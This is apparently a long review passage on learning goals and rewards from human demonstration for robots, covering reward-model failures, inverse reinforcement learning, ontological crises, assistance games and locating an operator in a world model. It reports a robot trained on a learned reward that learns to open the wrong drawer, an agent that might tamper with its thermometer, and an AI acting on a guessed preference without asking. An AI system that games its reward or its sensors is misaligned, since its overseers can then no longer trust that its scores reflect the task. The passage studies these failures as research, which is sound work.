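*FloMo* (Collins, Patel and colleagues, 2026) predicts the motion of everything in view, so it doesn't have to choose particular objects. The model tracks a grid of 4,096 points in three dimensions, measured from the camera's position in the first frame so that turning the head doesn't count as movement. It learned from about 81 hours of human video and 14 hours of robot recordings, and predicts robot actions along with the motion. In three tests with objects, movements or tasks that appeared only in the human video, such as pulling a string, a real robot succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. A version that predicted future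 images instead of motion succeeded in 2 of 30, and a version trained without human video succeeded in 1 of 15. Some of the tracked points lie on the person's hand, so these results don't show that object motion alone is enough.

*Human2Any* (2026) learns from human video how objects move relative to each other, then uses a motion planner to find movements that a particular robot can make. The same approach worked on a tabletop arm and a wheeled humanoid without training on real robot data. *From Human Videos to Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation Data* (2026) uses the paths of objects as its main reference for robots with two many-fingered hands. It adapts the hand movements to the robot with reinforcement learning, and produced thousands of simulated robot demonstrations from 12 human videos.

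### When a task only looks finished

A reward model trained on successful videos can learn which sights accompany success without learning what makes a task successful. In one case from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot was told to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. In the final frame, it was holding the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. The same model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

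Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models' judgments of real robot attempts with people's. On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks involving tools, they agreed only 52% to 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid struck the bowl, but all three models kept raising the reward. Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to a shortage of recorded failures. Showing one of the models real failure videos improved its agreement with people.

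Newer models still have this problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems on 1,117 real robot videos, labelled to show when each task advanced and when it went backwards. Robometer detected only 26% of the backward steps. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36% when it compared two frames at a time, but only about a third of the backward steps it reported were real. Placing an object in the wrong destination was especially hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. None of the systems could report that the camera's view was too poor to judge.

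The systems were better at judging whole attempts. The best three picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time. This makes them useful for sorting recordings, but a robot that trains on their scores as a reward searches for whatever scores well, including behavior they rate highly by mistake.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this search. They asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several and trained it on different rewards. Before training, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening a wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows the change in these rates in percentage points.

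| Reward used for training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer about as well as opening the right one. The robot's success rate alone would still suggest that Robometer had worked, because most of the early failures achieved nothing and scored badly. Suppose 20% of attempts open the right drawer, 10% open the wrong one and 70% open neither, and training triples the odds of both high-scoring outcomes relative to the third. The proportions become 60 : 30 : 70, so the right drawer rises to about 38% of attempts and the wrong one to about 19%.

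The effect also appeared on a real arm, where training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Luo and colleagues removed most of the effect by editing the images before scoring them. Software returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position in the image, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned any reward. The same edit would presumably hide a glass that the robot had knocked over on the way.

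### When a reward survives a change of body

Even a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can fail in a new body. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the fact that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For any function Φ of the state, adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Watching an optimal demonstrator therefore can't reveal whether the reward contains such a term.

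Suppose the rack is at position 3 on the counter, the cup starts at 0, and the person's action "+" moves it one place towards the rack. Let Φ(s) = s and ignore discounting. The extra term then adds a reward of 1 for each "+". An IRL program that learns a reward for each state and action may store this as a reward of 1 for the action "+". If the robot's motor turns the other way, so that "+" moves the cup away from the rack, the robot will be rewarded for going in the wrong direction. A reward of 1 whenever the cup is at position 3 avoids this problem, because the robot can work out which action gets the cup there.

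Fu and colleagues proved that a learned reward carries over to any new dynamics under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the state, and produces an optimal policy in the original domain.
- The original dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

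The learned reward then equals the true one apart from a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Conversely, they proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under every possible dynamics must also depend only on the state.

If the condition about links doesn't hold, a reward learned from a person can mislead a robot. Suppose a person crosses the kitchen at every step, from the counter to the sink or back, and chooses only which dish to carry. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the learned reward could include an extra 0.9 for being at the counter and −1 for being at the sink. Starting from the counter, these extras add up to 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 over each round trip, so they don't affect which dish the person carries. But a robot that can stand still could stay at the counter and collect 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total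 of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The reward depends only on the state and explains the person's behaviour perfectly, but it may keep the robot from doing the dishes.

Transfer can also fail when the person's true reward depends on actions. Suppose someone always uses the lower rack because raising an arm hurts. A learned reward that depends only on where the cup ends up can represent this habit only as a preference for cups on the lower rack. A robot that can easily reach the upper rack will then leave it empty, although the person would have been glad to have cups there.

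Fu and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a target in a maze, then moved the wall that had forced it to go round one side. Only their method with a state-only reward consistently reached the target in the new maze. In another experiment, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled two of its legs. Using the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. This reward captured much of the original goal, but not all of it. The robot scored 130, compared with −59 for the old policy and 316 for training on the true reward.

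The theorem assumes that only the dynamics change, and the ant kept the same state description before and after its injury. A person and a gripper, however, have different state descriptions. The condition "the index finger is through the handle" depends only on the state, but a robot without an index finger can't satisfy it. Many of these methods describe the goal in terms of objects because a condition like "the cup is on the rack" can be evaluated for either body.

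### What the demonstrator could have done instead

A learner that infers the goal still has to account for the demonstrator's body, as the example of the person with the sore arm shows. To work out why someone chose an action, it has to know what else they could have done.

A well-known experiment seemed to show that infants already understand this. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light panel by pressing it with her forehead. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports that infants copied the head movement when the adult's hands were resting on the table, but used their own hands when she had wrapped herself in a cloth that covered her hands, as though she were cold. On the "rational imitation" reading, the infants reasoned that an adult with free hands must have had a reason for using her head, whereas an adult holding a cloth had no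 choice.

Later studies cast doubt on this reading. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed that a conspicuous object, such as the cloth, may simply distract infants from the head movement. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were in each condition, the results were the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 46% of infants copied the head touch from memory, while only 2 of 41 infants in the control groups did so. But infants who had seen the adult's hands were no more likely to copy it than those who hadn't.

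Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed instead that infants copy an action when their own posture is similar to the adult's and the action has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that other explanations also fit the data behind that account. The experiment is weak evidence that infants reason about constraints, because a simpler process could produce the same pattern and the pattern doesn't always appear.

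The reasoning is sound whether or not infants use it. Suppose a learner thinks there is an 80% chance that the adult only wants the light on, and a 20% chance that she specifically wants to press it with her head. With free hands, someone who only wants light might use her head 5% of the time. After seeing the head touch, the probability that she wanted to use her head is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

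If her hands are under a cloth, she has to use her head even if she only wants the light on. The calculation becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%, the same as the prior, so the head touch gives no evidence about her goal. A learner that doesn't notice the cloth will be wrongly confident that using her head was part of the goal.

A camera can record some constraints on a person's actions, such as a cloth, but not others, such as a sore shoulder. XIRL and X-Sim account for neither kind. They treat the final scene or the path of the objects as what the person wanted, which is reasonable when a researcher has asked a healthy volunteer to do one task on a clear table.

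Demonstrators may also act differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the most efficient way to make coffee is a poor way to teach someone how. A good teacher might open a cupboard just to show where the spare coffee is, and a learner that assumes every action is efficient would have to infer some other reason for opening it.

### Wanting coffee and serving it

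Suppose a robot watches someone make coffee in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. If the robot adopted the person's reward function as its own, it might make a cup for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They propose that the robot should have one fixed objective, to increase the human's reward, and learn about that reward to do this better.

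The difference between adopting a person's goal and trying to help that person matters for some goals but not others. Suppose Ana puts her cup on the rack, and her goal is "the cup is on the rack". This goal doesn't refer to anyone, so the robot can adopt it word for word. The same arrangement of cup and rack satisfies it whether Ana or the robot puts the cup there. In this case, a robot pursuing the goal will do exactly what a robot trying to help Ana would do.

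Now suppose she takes the cup down and fills it with water because her goal is "I am no longer thirsty". We can write this as a reward with a blank for a person:

R(s; p) = 1 if *p* is not thirsty in state *s*, and 0 otherwise.

In Ana's own reward, *p* is Ana. A robot that adopts the goal as its own replaces Ana with itself as *p*. Since a robot is never thirsty, the goal is already met and the robot does nothing. A system that searched further for a robot equivalent of thirst might choose a low battery, and the robot would charge itself. To serve Ana, the robot has to keep her as *p* and bring her the water.

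A correspondence is meant to replace the person's body with the robot's, so matching thirst to a low battery can be reasonable. The match would be useful to a robot learning to look after itself by watching people, since it teaches the robot to stop and recharge when its battery runs low. In assistance, the same substitution gives the wrong result because it replaces the needs of the person being helped with the robot's own.

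A mapping between human and robot bodies can still help an assistant recognise that a person is reaching for a cup, or predict which shelves she can't reach. It is less reliable as a guide to what the robot should do, even when the goal is clear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who can make two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and a robot that can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, she makes two paperclips when working alone. A robot that copies this choice makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50.

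An imitation learner also doesn't need the demonstrator once the recording ends. X-Sim's reward depends only on the poses of objects, so its robot would put a shoe on the rack in the same way even if the shoe's owner had moved away. To serve a person, a robot has to keep track of that person, because what they want will change. If a robot adopts the goal "the cup is on the rack" from Ana's demonstration, and she takes the cup down the next morning to make tea, the robot will put it back as soon as she lets go of it.

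The robot also has to keep track of whose thirst it is trying to relieve. If Ben comes into the kitchen and has a drink while Ana is out, the robot shouldn't conclude that Ana is no longer thirsty. When Ana comes back in a different coat, the robot has to recognise her as the same person.

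## Translating a goal from one world model to another

A goal such as "the cup is on the rack" only makes sense in a model that contains cups and racks. A robot that keeps learning may replace its model with a better one, and the robot must then translate its goal into the new model, even if its body stays the same. A goal that refers to states in the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one, a problem de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

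De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers gave it a model based on classical physics and defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not contain atoms as distinct objects. It can now predict the world better, but it can't tell which of the predicted outcomes to prefer.

One way around this problem is to define the goal by sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the room, not the thermometer, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with the thermometer.

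### Two models that simulate each other

De Blanc's own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then enters a new state that depends on that symbol and the previous state, and produces a sensor symbol that depends only on the new state. For each motor symbol x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each current state to each next state. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

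The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way. Despite its name, φ⁻¹ doesn't have to be an exact inverse. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what T₁ˣ gives directly. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way, and both should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

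Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences over the states. For true probabilities p and approximate probabilities q, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when p and q are equal, and infinite when q assigns zero probability to something that can happen.

The sensor terms above follow de Blanc's text, where A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀. The paper's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ instead, which must be a mistake. A₀φ already gives the sensor readings for each new state, so there is nothing left to translate with φ⁻¹. In de Blanc's example, the tables are the wrong sizes to multiply in the printed order.

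If U is the old utility function, which gives each old state a value, the new one is U∘φ. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states that φ maps it to, weighted by their probabilities.

### Five cells instead of four

De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose world model is a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and stays in place if it tries to go past an end. Its sensors distinguish the left end, the right end and anywhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

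De Blanc found the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The program found several local optima, and the table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column is an added example, in which the old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 because the agent wants to be as far right as possible.

| New cell | Old cell given by φ | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if further right is better |
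|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The goal is mapped to the right end, as most people would expect, but the old model still simulates the new one badly in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from new cell 3 always takes the agent to cell 4, but translating through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 36%, with 50% for cell 5 and 14% for cell 3. This doesn't harm the original goal, because φ is certain about the ends.

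### What differs from a map between bodies

Kim and colleagues' reductions between a robot's domain and a person's also have to preserve the results of actions. Both methods then use the state map, one to transfer a policy and the other to transfer a goal. With a translated goal, the agent can make a new plan, which is useful if it finds a better route in the new model.

A reduction depends on the task, but de Blanc searches for φ without using the goal and applies the goal afterwards. De Blanc also accepts approximate maps, while a reduction is exact.

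The most important difference is that De Blanc's formula uses the same action x in both T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ, so it has no counterpart to Kim and colleagues' action map, ψ. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) draws the same distinction between classical bisimulation, which compares the effects of the same action in two states, and more general maps, which can relabel the actions differently in each state.

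De Blanc treats the motor and sensor symbols as fixed features of the agent's body and excludes models that use different ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors are replaced. Imitation across bodies starts with this problem, because a person's muscles and eyes share no symbols with a robot's motors and cameras.

### A corridor without labels

Suppose the agent in the four-cell corridor gets a new body and learns a new model of the same corridor from scratch. The old model labels the cells 1 to 4 from left to right and has the commands "left" and "right". The new model labels them a to d in the same order and has the commands p, which moves the agent towards a, and q, which moves it towards d. The program starts with no mapping between the two sets of cells or commands. In both models the sensors report only "end" or "middle", so they can't distinguish the left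 end from the right.

If the program can choose how to pair the commands as well as the cells, two solutions fit perfectly:

| | a | b | c | d | p | q | Where the goal lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | left | right | d, the right end |
| Reversal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | right | left | a, the left end |

Under the reversal, for example, moving from b to c with q becomes moving left from 3 to 2, which the old model predicts correctly. Every term in the objective is zero for both solutions. An agent that happened to find the reversal would walk to the left end and stay there, and its score would not show the error.

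The program would assign 100% probability to one of the two ends. A map that gave each cell a 50% chance of being its mirror image would predict movements badly and score worse than either solution.

The walker that Fickinger and colleagues trained to imitate a cheetah sometimes moved backwards because of a similar ambiguity. In the corridor, however, the agent's own goal gets reversed, and no imitation is involved.

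As with the two doors, the symmetry does harm only because it changes the goal. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves that optimal policies carry over under any one-to-one renaming of states and actions that preserves the probabilities of both next states and rewards. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) gives the example of a ball-throwing robot, for which the mirror image of a good left-handed throw is a good right-handed one. Reversing the corridor preserves the next-state probabilities but moves the reward to the other end.

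One anchor is enough to rule out the reversal. Suppose someone tells the program that q means "right". The reversal matches cell a to the old right end, so it predicts that q will leave the agent in a. The agent actually moves to b, so the divergence becomes infinite. A mat at the right end would also work, as in the two-door room, if both sets of sensors report it with the same symbol.

De Blanc's original corridor has two anchors, since the commands keep their names and the ends look different, and either would have been enough. An engineer could therefore replace the agent's motors first, use the old sensors to work out what the new commands do, and then replace the sensors. Replacing both at once would remove both anchors. A person and a robot never share a body, so the anchors between them must come from elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues mention keypoint-guided optimal transport, which uses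 a few matched pairs, when they are available, to guide the rest of the matching.

### What matching the structure leaves open

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The corridor is also an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes discussions of the subject for usually relying on examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a slight variant of the corridor example, in which the agent discovers that its corridor is one row of a four-by-four grid, although it can still move only left and right. The goal still makes sense, because every row has a right end. But if the top row has five squares and the agent is in the second row, it can never reach the square furthest to the right. De Blanc's method would probably still choose the end of the agent's own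 row if the sensors report "right end" there. Whether that is correct depends on why someone wanted the agent at the right end.

Pärnpuu argues that ontological crises are several problems of different difficulty. The problem is easiest when a law connects the old concept to the new one, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. The problem is harder when many low-level states produce the same high-level one, as different patterns of brain activity can all be pain. De Blanc's φ can in principle handle this, because it can map many new states to one old state. The problem is hardest when the concepts of two theories have no logical relation. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in taking this to be true of Newton's and Einstein's physics.

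A translated goal can also be too coarse. Suppose a finer model splits each of the four old cells in two, and φ sends both halves to the same old cell. If the old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones are worth 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The agent then has no reason to take the last step to the right, although someone who wanted it as far right as possible would presumably want it to take that step.

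The article *ontology identification* discusses an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the agent's old model treats atoms as indivisible, the agent has to decide what counts as carbon once it learns about nuclei. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Matching the old model to the new one by structure would probably count both as carbon, but the programmers may not have wanted that. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where knowing all the facts about its brain doesn't settle how much we should care about the chimpanzee.

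According to the same article, nobody has a candidate formula for redefining a goal in a new ontology. De Blanc's formula seems to be a candidate, although it covers only small finite models and doesn't address cases like carbon-14.

The agent may also never adopt a new ontology. If it can consider only universes made of classical atoms, its best explanation of quantum experiments may be that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating them. It might then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer. De Blanc's method doesn't solve this problem because it applies only after the agent has accepted the new model.

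### Concepts that survive a change of model

Later work has looked for concepts that are guaranteed to have a translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent has to account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so that once you know the latent, knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂ any further.

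Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. It is sufficient because all the information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent, including the information that determines Alice's. They call a latent that meets this condition natural.

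Temperature is one example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature from any sizeable chunk, and once you know it, knowing the details of one chunk barely helps you predict a distant one. De Blanc's agent therefore has some reason to expect that its new model will still contain temperature in some form, even if it no longer contains atoms. The theorem applies only where the old and new models make the same predictions, though it allows for small errors.

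In another example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving about 0.06 bits of uncertainty on average (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). So any latent that fully explains the connection between the batches must determine the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob are talking about the same observables. Suppose every bias was equally likely at the start, and Bob records the flips as 0s and 1s without saying which is heads. Swapping heads and tails leaves the predictions unchanged, so Alice's "mostly heads" could translate into either "mostly 0" or "mostly 1". Wentworth and Lorell also note that the agents have to work out which words refer to which latents.

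*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) examines concepts whose defining features no longer occur together when the world changes. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart always went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. An AI police officer with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. De Blanc's objective would probably give mixed results, because a patient whose heart has stopped during surgery has the same pulse reading as a dead person but often recovers, which the dead in the old model never do.

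Franklin and colleagues propose extending such a concept to preserve as much of its meaning as possible, and retraining the AI as the world changes. Their paper describes what a good translation should achieve but doesn't give a general procedure for deciding which part of the meaning to preserve.

People could supply that information through examples. One contributor to the discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* considers an AI that learns the translation from a limited set of human answers to factual questions. The contributor asks where the AI would get information about human values if a correct translation depends on them, since the answers were deliberately restricted to questions of fact.

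Another option in *ontology identification* is to limit the AI to models written in a causal language that people can read, so that programmers can look for a category such as "diamond" themselves. They might have to look again after each change of model. The AI could also ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. But it would have to find the programmers in its new model, and if it had defined them as made of carbon atoms, that definition may no longer work either.

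## Finding a person inside a learned world model

An AI that learned its model purely by predicting observations has no definition of its programmers. An AI that has to find its programmers again after changing its model at least began with such a definition, and the formal theory of assistance includes one from the start.

### The human player

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game by listing its parts:

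M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players receive. P₀ is the distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. Only the human learns θ at the start. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. Some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history.

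In the paperclip example from earlier, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 of each. Making two paperclips earns her 2θ + 90θ = 92θ in total, and making one of each earns her 1 + 50 = 51. She should make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55. At θ = 0.52 she should make one of each, although she would make two paperclips if she were working alone.

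The robot can learn from Ana's choice because the game lists her three options and shows which one she took. Suppose instead that the robot has only a learned world model, and finds two new paperclips and two new staples on a desk that Ana shares with Ben. If each of them made two items, Ana may have made two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Depending on which it was, the robot should make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

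To recover what the game supplied, the AI would have to decide which structure in its model represents Ana and what counts as part of her. Suppose she relies on a shopping list instead of her memory, and someone crosses out the milk. That person has changed what she wants if the list is part of her, but has only misled her if it isn't.

Ana's actions are just as hard to identify. When she knocks a cup off the counter with her elbow, an AI that treats the cup's fall as her action will conclude that she wanted the cup on the floor. The model's variable for Ana must also keep representing her as the model learns. A variable that tracked Ana while she lived alone might turn out to track whoever is standing at the counter, and the robot would then start serving Ben when he stood there.

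The AI needs a way to recognise the person in its world model. Searching for anything that pursues a goal isn't enough, because almost any system can be described as maximising some reward.

### Scoring the candidates

A 2022 proposal, *finding goals in the world model*, tries to provide this. It assumes an AI built from separate parts, like the game-playing system EfficientZero but with a much larger world model. The world model learns only to predict. A program called the agentometer searches it for agents, and another program recognises the operator, the person the AI should serve. Together they produce a probability distribution over the policies the operator may be following. A "utiliscope" converts this into a distribution over utility functions, which assign values to sequences of the model's internal states. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted results have high value.

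The central quantity measures how well a policy π serves a utility function U:

g(π | U) = −log₂ P[average of U(π′, e) ≥ average of U(π, e)].

Here π′ is a policy drawn at random from a prior ξ, and the averages run over the possible worlds e. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as Ana's at getting the cup onto the rack, then g = 10. The probability that the operator has utility function U is

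P(U) ∝ 2^g(π | U) × 2^−K(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. No program can calculate K in general, so a real system would have to approximate it.

Suppose "cup on the rack" takes 20 bits to specify and has g = 10. Its weight is then 2^(10 − 20) = 2^−10. Ana once dropped a cup, and a utility function that made an exception for that day would fit her behaviour slightly better. If the exception raises g to 12 but takes another 15 bits to specify, the weight falls to 2^(12 − 35) = 2^−23, about 8,000 times smaller. The dropped cup therefore counts as a mistake under the formula, which assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. According to the proposal, a better version would also give less weight to implausibly high values of g.

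The result depends heavily on the prior over policies. Suppose a utility function that rewards Ana for making exactly the movements she makes takes 500 bits to specify. If every movement is a choice between two equally likely options, g for this function rises by one bit with each movement. After 491 movements its weight is 2^−9, which is greater than the cup goal's weight if that goal's g is still 10, and the ratio between the two weights doubles with each further movement. A prior that favours policies with short descriptions would stop this growth, because g could then never exceed the description length of Ana's policy, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the cup goal ends up with the greater weight.

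The method was tested on a simple example with very small sets of policies, environments and utility functions. The boundary between the agent and its environment was fixed in advance, so the test covered the scoring but not the search for the agent.

They admit that it is unclear, "even in principle", how to identify all the computations in a neural network's world model. The formula also requires replacing the operator's policy with other policies and predicting what would happen. For Ana, that would require finding the part of the network that represents her decisions and changing it without disturbing the part that represents the cup.

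One commenter objected that "all the secret sauce" is in the agentometer, since a tool that could extract complete policies could presumably find preferences directly. The reply was that the extraction can be crude. The AI could list every computation in the model and use g to find the ones that are agents. Because g measures competence and ignores internal structure, it should work even if the AI represents people in a very unfamiliar way.

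This reduces the problem to listing the computations, which is still very hard. According to the reply, one could search subnetworks or pairs of regions in the network's activation space, but neither search is practical. A network of only 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of units. Even with a complete list, chess programs, thermometers or evolution might score highest, because they have simpler goals than Ana and may pursue them more effectively. The operator recogniser has to exclude all of these, but the proposal describes it only as a simple classifier.

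Another commenter cited work by Stuart Armstrong showing that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate an imperfect agent's goals from its way of pursuing them. The proposal addresses this by also assuming that the operator is competent. That narrows the choice of explanations, but where Ana is bad at getting what she wants, it will favour goals that her mistakes happen to serve.

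### Acting on a guess about what someone wants

Even a good estimate of Ana's utility function can lead to bad decisions, as a third commenter pointed out. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana wants her half-full cup emptied. Doing what she wants is worth 1, and doing the opposite is worth −1. Emptying the cup has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and leaving it has an expected value of −0.2. If asking has no downside, the AI can ask Ana and then do what she wants, which has an expected value of 1.

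An AI that judged every future by its present estimate would expect that, after asking, it would empty the cup 60% of the time and leave it 40% of the time. It would value asking at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.04, so it would empty the cup without asking. The assistance game avoids this error because the robot's payoff depends on the true θ, which makes information about θ valuable. The commenter worried that extracting a utility function and giving it to a separate planner would bring the error back, and hoped that the AI could instead refer to a concept inside its world model.

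Ana might not accept the AI's description of her. The most accurate predictive model might treat her late-night snacking as an expression of her values, whereas she regards it as a lapse. A commenter on the proposal suggested that an AI should model people as they want to be modelled, by using what it learns about their preferences to revise its choice of model. The proposers liked the idea and asked whether the commenter's own series of posts formalised it. The commenter said it didn't, because a formal version would, for now, hide the hard problems in undefined parts, such as a function for comparing plans in different ontologies.

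### Who could have prevented the AI

The 2022 proposal is a simplified, less rigorous relative of alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). PreDCA relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy explains in an interview with Filan (2022) in episode *14* of the podcast AXRP. The theory addresses naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself.

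Most learning agents predict their own observations. If such an agent has a theory of physics, it also needs "bridge rules" that connect the physical world to its sensor readings. A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the universe from the outside, with the AI as one part of it, and covers both physical facts and the outputs of programs. "Infra-Bayesian" means handling uncertainty with hypotheses that can leave some probabilities unspecified.

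In this theory, the universe is running a program if the universe would look different if the program had produced a different output. A calculator on Ana's counter multiplies 17 by 23 and displays 391. If the multiplication had come out as 392, the display would show 392, so the universe is running the multiplication program. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform applies this test to all programs. It gives the AI a list of the computations in its world, which the 2022 proposal lacks. The AI can then score each program by g(π | U) − K(U), using the utility function U that gives the highest score. The score measures how much like an agent the program is, and U describes the program's probable goal.

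PreDCA finds the right agent by checking which agents were responsible for the AI's existence. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. Ana could have left the robot in its box, so she is a precursor. The chess program on her phone isn't, however well it plays. Her parents and the robot's engineers are also precursors, so Kosoy later added a measure of closeness between an agent and the AI, based on how quickly and strongly each one's actions affect what the other observes. Ana reads everything on the robot's screen and stands in front of its camera, while her parents influence it only indirectly.

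PreDCA also keeps the reference fixed by defining the user as the person who existed before the AI did, so the AI can't make its task easier by changing what she wants. But if Ana switches from coffee to tea a year later, the AI will take this into account only as much as the earlier Ana cared about her later choices. Kosoy lists a related weakness, which is that once the AI is confident it has found its users and their goals, it will defer to them only as much as those goals require.

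The definition of a precursor fails when a hypothesis makes it certain that Ana switches the robot on, because asking what would have happened if she hadn't produces a contradiction. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave her choice open.

A critic found a similar difficulty in the test for running programs. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in a set of axioms, another looks for a proof that there is none, and exactly one of them will succeed. The result of the first program also gives the result of the second, so a computer running the first counts as running the second too. The critic asked whether the computer could also count as containing a person whose reaction depended on that result. Kosoy replied that a person involves many computations besides that one reaction, and the computer would contain no information about the others.

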